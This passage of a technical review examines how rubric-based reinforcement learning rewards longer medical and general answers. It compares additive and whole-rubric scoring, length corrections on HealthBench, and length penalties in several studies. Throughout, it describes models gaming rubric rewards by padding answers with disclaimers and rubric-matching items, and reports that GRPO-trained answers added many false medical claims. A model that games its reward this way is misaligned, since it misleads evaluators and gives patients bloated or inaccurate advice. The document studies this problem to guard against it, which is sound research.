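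A breakdown of the raw scores on HealthBench Hard suggests that training added useful content but also some unnecessary content. Completeness rose by 24.4 points and awareness of the user's context by 27.3, while accuracy rose by 9.1 and communication quality fell by 3.2. Of the benchmark's seven themes, the one that tests whether the level of detail suits the task improved least, by 8.5 points.

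Length probably doesn't explain all of the gain in context awareness. Kimi-K3 wrote the example answers with a prompt that told it to ask for missing information and check the user's assumptions. NAVER also tried this prompt with four models on HealthBench Professional. All four scored higher with it, both before and after the length correction, but NAVER doesn't report by how much.

The corrected figures may not be exact, because OpenAI estimated its rates with its own models and graders, whereas NAVER used GPT-5-mini as the judge. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.1 on Hard in NAVER's tests and 31.1 in OpenAI's. If the choice of judge changes the score that much, it may also change how much credit extra text receives.

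### What additive scoring bought

NAVER also directly compared additive and whole-rubric rewards in a specialist model that reasons before answering. The table shows the results after 200 steps. The last column gives the share of positively weighted criteria that answers met during training.

| Reward | Hard, raw | Hard, corrected | Professional, raw | Professional, corrected | Training criteria met |
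|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 | 89.6% |
| Whole-rubric | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 72.9% |

The additive reward produces higher raw scores than whole-rubric scoring on both benchmarks, but much lower length-corrected scores. Its final answers grew to about twice the length. On HealthBench Hard, the length deductions imply about 8,700 characters compared with 4,400. NAVER suggests that a judge giving a single overall score stops raising it once further items no longer change its assessment. NAVER chose whole-rubric scoring for KMed-31B.

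Even without the correction, the additive reward produced a small gain for the amount of text it added. Answers grew by about 4,300 characters and scores on Hard rose by 5.7 points, whereas OpenAI's rate predicts a rise of nearly 34. Some shortfall is natural, because an answer that already covers the main criteria has fewer left to meet. But the added text made up half of the answer, and most of it evidently contained little that the physicians who wrote the rubrics had asked for.

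Whole-rubric scoring doesn't always limit length this well. In the ProRubric study, answers from whole-rubric scoring were only 1,000 characters shorter than those from additive scoring. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so the reason for the difference is unclear. NAVER also didn't have people, or judges without a rubric, compare the two sets of answers.

### Concise, default and detailed answers

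The value of any correction depends on its rate, and a benchmark in Chinese shows in more detail how much that rate varies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* tests whether models can apply medical guidelines to patients. Some scenarios state the clinical question. Others, which the researchers call real-world scenarios, present a complete laboratory report and require the model to find the problem.

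DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 406 of these scenarios in three versions, one asking for a concise but complete interpretation, one simply for an interpretation, and one for a detailed interpretation. The median answer grew from about 506 characters in the concise version to 1,905 in the detailed version for DeepSeek, and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen.

Scores rose with length for both models, even though added text could introduce one of the safety-critical errors listed for the scenario, which would reduce the answer's score to zero. For each model and type of scenario, the researchers fitted a line through the three average scores. The table gives the slopes as points per 1,000 characters on a 100-point scale, with 95% intervals.

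| Type of scenario | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Stated clinical question | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) |
| Laboratory report | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

The researchers applied the average, about 5.8 points, to all ten models in the benchmark. But on scenarios with a stated question, extra text seems to have raised DeepSeek's scores nearly twice as much as Qwen's. A shared rate would then subtract too little from the scores of DeepSeek's long answers and too much from those of Qwen's. OpenAI's rates could cause the same problem when other developers apply them to their own models. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

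The correction changed the rankings less than it did for KMed-31B. On the laboratory reports, all ten models kept their places. On the scenarios with a stated question, the rank correlation between raw and corrected scores was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers there, fell from second to fourth, swapping places with Kimi-K3. GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of the shortest answers, overtook DeepSeek-V4-Pro for fifth place. Baichuan-M4 stayed first by a wide margin.

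The researchers warn that their instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so the slope combines both effects. For instance, a model asked for detail might name the guideline behind its conclusion, which many criteria in this benchmark require and which a clinician could use to check the advice. Subtracting the slope then removes the value of this real improvement along with the reward for padding. The same objection applies to OpenAI's verbosity settings. The researchers therefore present their corrected scores as a sensitivity check and don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

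### Where a straight line fails

A straight-line correction for length also assumes that each additional character adds the same amount to the score in a short answer as in a long one. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) found a different pattern on HealthBench Professional. Their system, MDIA, passes each question through a series of prompted models, with no additional training. Its answers averaged 47 out of 100 when they were under 2,000 characters, 68 at 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and 71 at 4,000 to 5,000.

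The two shortest groups differ by 21 points, several times what OpenAI's rate would predict for roughly a thousand extra characters. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gap to short answers leaving out specific clinical facts that the rubrics require. That is plausible, but they compared answers to different questions, and the system may have written its shortest answers to questions it handled badly for other reasons. The result is a reason not to assume that shorter answers are better, but it doesn't establish a minimum length.

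The length-correction formula adds points for every character below 2,000, so a blank answer that met no criteria, good or bad, would receive 15.7 points on Hard. NAVER's additive model, whose answers averaged 56.2 before the correction, scores about a quarter of that after it, though few clinicians would prefer a blank answer to the model's.

The deduction can also be much larger than anything the extra text could have added to the score. In the ProRubric study, additive training added 8,700 characters to the average HealthBench answer and raised coverage by 5.5 points, but OpenAI's rate for that benchmark would deduct 52 points. A corrected score close to zero therefore mostly means that the answers are far longer than those for which the rate makes sense. It doesn't mean that the model would do that badly if it wrote 2,000 characters.

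AlpacaEval's correction handles very long answers better, because its length term levels off as the difference in length grows, and it fits a separate length effect for each model. But both corrections use only the number of characters, so they treat necessary and unnecessary text alike.

Suppose an answer about chest pain on HealthBench Hard includes an extra 250-character warning about when to call an ambulance. The length correction lowers its score by about 2 points. If the warning meets a criterion that carries 5% of the rubric's positive weight, the score still rises by about 3 points overall. If the rubric's writer forgot to include the warning, the score falls by about 2 points, as it would if the answer had repeated 250 characters of an earlier paragraph.

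The correction also does little to discourage padding that matches the rubric. A 60-character reminder to consult a doctor lowers the score on HealthBench Hard by less than half a point, and it raises the score overall if it meets even a minor criterion. A policy trained on the corrected score would learn to pack more rubric items into fewer words. Its answers would probably get shorter, but they could still be full of disclaimers and bare mentions of rubric items. Separating these from useful advice requires examining what each sentence contributes, as Ryu and colleagues did with their measure of precision.

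## Training runs that limited answer length

Correcting a benchmark score for length does not shorten the answers, so developers who want shorter answers have to change the training. Shorter answers may keep their quality or lose content that readers needed, and some studies include no test that could distinguish these outcomes.

### Audio reasoning with and without a penalty

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about recordings. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives the letter of its answer, so the response lengths are almost entirely reasoning. Because many users never read the reasoning, these lengths are only indirect evidence about padded answers.

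The researchers compared three rewards. Plain GRPO paid only for a correct choice and the right format. Another reward also paid for reasoning that met the criteria in a rubric, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for each question and revised during training. The full method added a charge for length. For reasoning of $|o|$ tokens, its reward was

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\mathrm{correct}} + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\mathrm{rubric}} + 0.15\left(1 - \frac{|o|}{256}\right).$$

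The length penalty applies from the first token, so 256 sets its scale and is not a limit. Every 100 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.06. With five equally weighted criteria, meeting one more adds 0.10, which raises the net reward only if it takes fewer than about 170 extra tokens. The penalty is only 0.60 at the output limit of 1,024 tokens, so the model never gains by giving up a correct choice to shorten its answer.

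Under plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing. With rubrics but no length penalty, they grew and became increasingly unstable. Yu and colleagues call this growth unbounded, although the output limit would eventually have stopped it. With the penalty, length stayed within a narrow range. The paper plots these lengths but doesn't list their values. The table gives accuracy in percent on three audio benchmarks.

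| Reward | Response length in training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Plain GRPO | Shrank almost to zero | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Evolving rubrics, no length charge | Grew throughout | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| Evolving rubrics with length charge | Stable | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

Plain GRPO raised the MMAU score by 10.0 points, compared with 12.8 for the full method, even though the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning. Many of these questions evidently need little written reasoning. The 2.8-point gap might come from losing useful reasoning, but it might also come from the rubric reward, which plain GRPO lacked.

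The evidence that the length penalty shortened text without reducing accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy, which is doubtful. The gains of 0.6 to 1.2 points are smaller than the sampling error on MMAU and MMAR, which is 1.3 to 1.5 points with 1,000 questions each. When the researchers lowered the penalty's weight from 0.15 to 0.05, accuracy was 63.7 on MMAR and about 64.3 on MMSU, below the run with no penalty. Differences between runs therefore seem to be about as large as the penalty's effect. The researchers also chose the weight of 0.15 using the same benchmarks.

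Every initial rubric already contained one criterion for focused, efficient reasoning, but answers still grew longer, possibly because the method, like DR Tulu, deletes criteria that don't distinguish between the eight responses to a question. In a printed example about footsteps in a field, it had deleted the criterion for focus. Once that criterion is gone, the rubric discourages padding only if Gemini writes a new criterion against it, whereas the length penalty applies throughout training.

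### Baichuan-M2's reward for shorter answers

*Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical report on a medical model with 32 billion parameters, describes a more cautious approach. During rubric training, the model tended to "cover everything", which made its answers repetitive, lengthened its reasoning and gave users more to read. But the developers also thought medical answers needed a certain amount of detail. They therefore rewarded brevity only when the answers were already good:

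$$R_{\mathrm{length}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{4}{\sqrt{|o|}} & \text{if } q > \text{threshold and } R_{\mathrm{rubric}} \ge q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is a percentile of the rubric scores for the group of answers to one prompt. The report's text gives the 80th percentile, but its formula computes the 20th. In a group of ten, the 80th percentile would limit the bonus to roughly the best two answers. The 20th would give it to about eight, but only if nearly the whole group had scored above the threshold.

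An output of 1,600 tokens earns a bonus of 0.10 and one of 800 tokens earns 0.14, so halving the longer output gains 0.04. That is less than the reward for meeting a criterion that carries 5% of the rubric's weight. Halving a 400-token output gains 0.08. The bonus therefore gives the weakest incentive to shorten long outputs, where padding is most likely. The formula counts every token of the output, which for this model appears to include its reasoning.

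The developers also removed the KL penalty, which in the ProRubric study's medical runs had kept answers closest to their original length. The report plots results on a random subset of HealthBench, where length fell while the score continued to rise, but it gives no numbers, so the size of the reduction is unclear. HealthBench tends to favour longer answers, so the rising score is fairly good evidence that the shorter answers covered the same medical content.

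Medical experts also compared Baichuan-M2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred Baichuan-M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, partly because it was more concise. But the two models differ in many ways, and the experts did not compare versions of Baichuan-M2 trained with and without the bonus.

Later work on the series had other aims. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) focused on getting the model to question patients and make fewer false statements. Baichuan-M4 adds a memory of the patient for continuing care, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*.

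### Criteria written during training

A model can also detect padding and write new criteria against it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show why this is needed with a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mention limewater turning milky, so an answer that also discusses how the resulting solid behaves in acid, which the question didn't ask about, still gets full marks.

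The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on human-written rubrics. At each step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers. One answer in each pair came from the current policy and the other from either the untrained model or the policy one step earlier. o3-mini looked for differences that the rubric did not cover, including signs that an answer was exploiting the rubric, and turned them into about eight new criteria. One of these required an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

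However, many of the new criteria require more text. For one chemistry question about how to make a compound, o3-mini added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43. One criterion, for concision, has a weight of 3, while five others with a combined weight of 13 require the answer to cover reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route, costs and larger-scale production.

The paper does not report answer lengths, but it gives AlpacaEval win rates with and without the length correction. A wider gap between the two suggests longer answers.

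| Reward | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 1.8 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| Same rubrics plus the universal requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 14.1 |
| Same rubrics plus new criteria (compared with untrained model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 22.5 |
| Same rubrics plus new criteria (compared with previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

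Human-written rubrics raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length. Adding new criteria raised the corrected rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points over those rubrics, so some real improvement is likely. The gap between the raw and corrected rates also widened, which suggests that answers became longer despite the criteria against over-enumeration.

The universal requirement of Viswanathan and colleagues, which asks for a direct answer without excess information, had the opposite effect on the gap between raw and corrected win rates. It lowered the raw rate by 2.0 points and raised the corrected rate by 2.3, as we would expect if it removed some padding. Neither change is much larger than the sampling error of about 1.6 points. The original checklist study did not include this comparison.

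Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric. The trained model won 62.2% of comparisons with human-written rubrics alone, 59.1% with the universal requirement and about 68% with the new criteria. But the judge's instructions were to ignore length while considering depth and level of detail, among other things. Ryu and colleagues' precision-trained model also did far better under these instructions than under the Scale AI study's, so this judge may have rewarded surplus detail.

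In a separate run on science problems, new criteria raised GPQA-Diamond scores by 1.4 to 1.9 points over human-written rubrics, a difference of only three or four questions. None of these tests can show whether the new criteria reduced padding.

### Training without a rubric judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, removed the judge from training altogether. Their method uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays unchanged, sees the prompt and the rubric. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher gives the probabilities it would assign to the next one, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. For a prompt $x$ with rubric $C$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the student minimises

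$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\left(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures how far apart they are (a clipped Jensen–Shannon divergence).

The method has no length penalty, but it removes the direct reward for meeting each additional criterion. The end of an answer is also a token, so the student can learn from the teacher when to stop.

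The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on the RubricHub prompts from the Scale AI study, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. With Qwen2.5 models, GRPO's answers were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as those from self-distillation at each run's best checkpoint, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long at the last checkpoint. In medicine, self-distillation raised the 7B model's rubric coverage from 25.1% to 37.0% despite its shorter answers, compared with 35.5% for GRPO.

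On HealthBench, the self-distilled 7B model scored 30.1 and the GRPO model 32.9. At the rate OpenAI uses to correct HealthBench scores for length, about 470 extra characters would account for the whole difference, though the self-distilled model's shorter answers may have omitted something the physicians wanted.

GPT-5.4 split the answers to 300 HealthBench questions into medical claims and judged whether each claim was correct. The figures for the trained models come from step 450, near the end of training.

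| Model | Claims per answer | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.8 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 35.1% |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 45.1% |

GRPO's answers contained about four more true claims than the shorter, self-distilled answers, but also about eight more false ones. More than half of the claims that GRPO added relative to the untrained model were false.

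In the Scale AI study's run with the stronger training judge, the share of false claims hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's leniency may explain the difference. The new count is limited because GPT-5.4 checked the claims without consulting sources and counted those that were oversimplified or missing a critical caveat as false. This may be part of why nearly a third of the untrained model's claims were counted as false. Rezaei and colleagues treat the count only as supporting evidence. They did not have people or rubric-free judges compare the answers, so it is unclear which ones patients would prefer.

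With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, GRPO roughly matched self-distillation's best coverage in medicine (36.7% compared with 36.8%), but its answers were longer at the end of training, at about 1,200 tokens compared with 700. In science, GRPO had higher coverage than self-distillation (39.2% compared with 35.9%) and longer final answers (about 1,200 tokens compared with 900). Some of the extra text in the science answers probably contained material listed in the rubrics.

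The researchers also tried giving the teacher a sample answer in place of the rubric. For the 7B model, this produced longer medical answers with lower coverage, 34.0% at best compared with 36.8%. They attribute the lower coverage to criteria missing from the sample answer. The answers may have been longer simply because the teacher's instructions in this version also included "be comprehensive".

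Qwen3 models that reason before answering followed a different pattern. In medicine, GRPO and self-distillation both lengthened the output by a few hundred tokens. In science, GRPO made the output shorter than the untrained model's, while self-distillation made it slightly longer. These lengths include the reasoning, which makes up about 70% of the tokens, so GRPO may not have shortened the answers themselves. The 8B model's science coverage rose from 46.0% to 47.7% with GRPO and to 50.3% with self-distillation.
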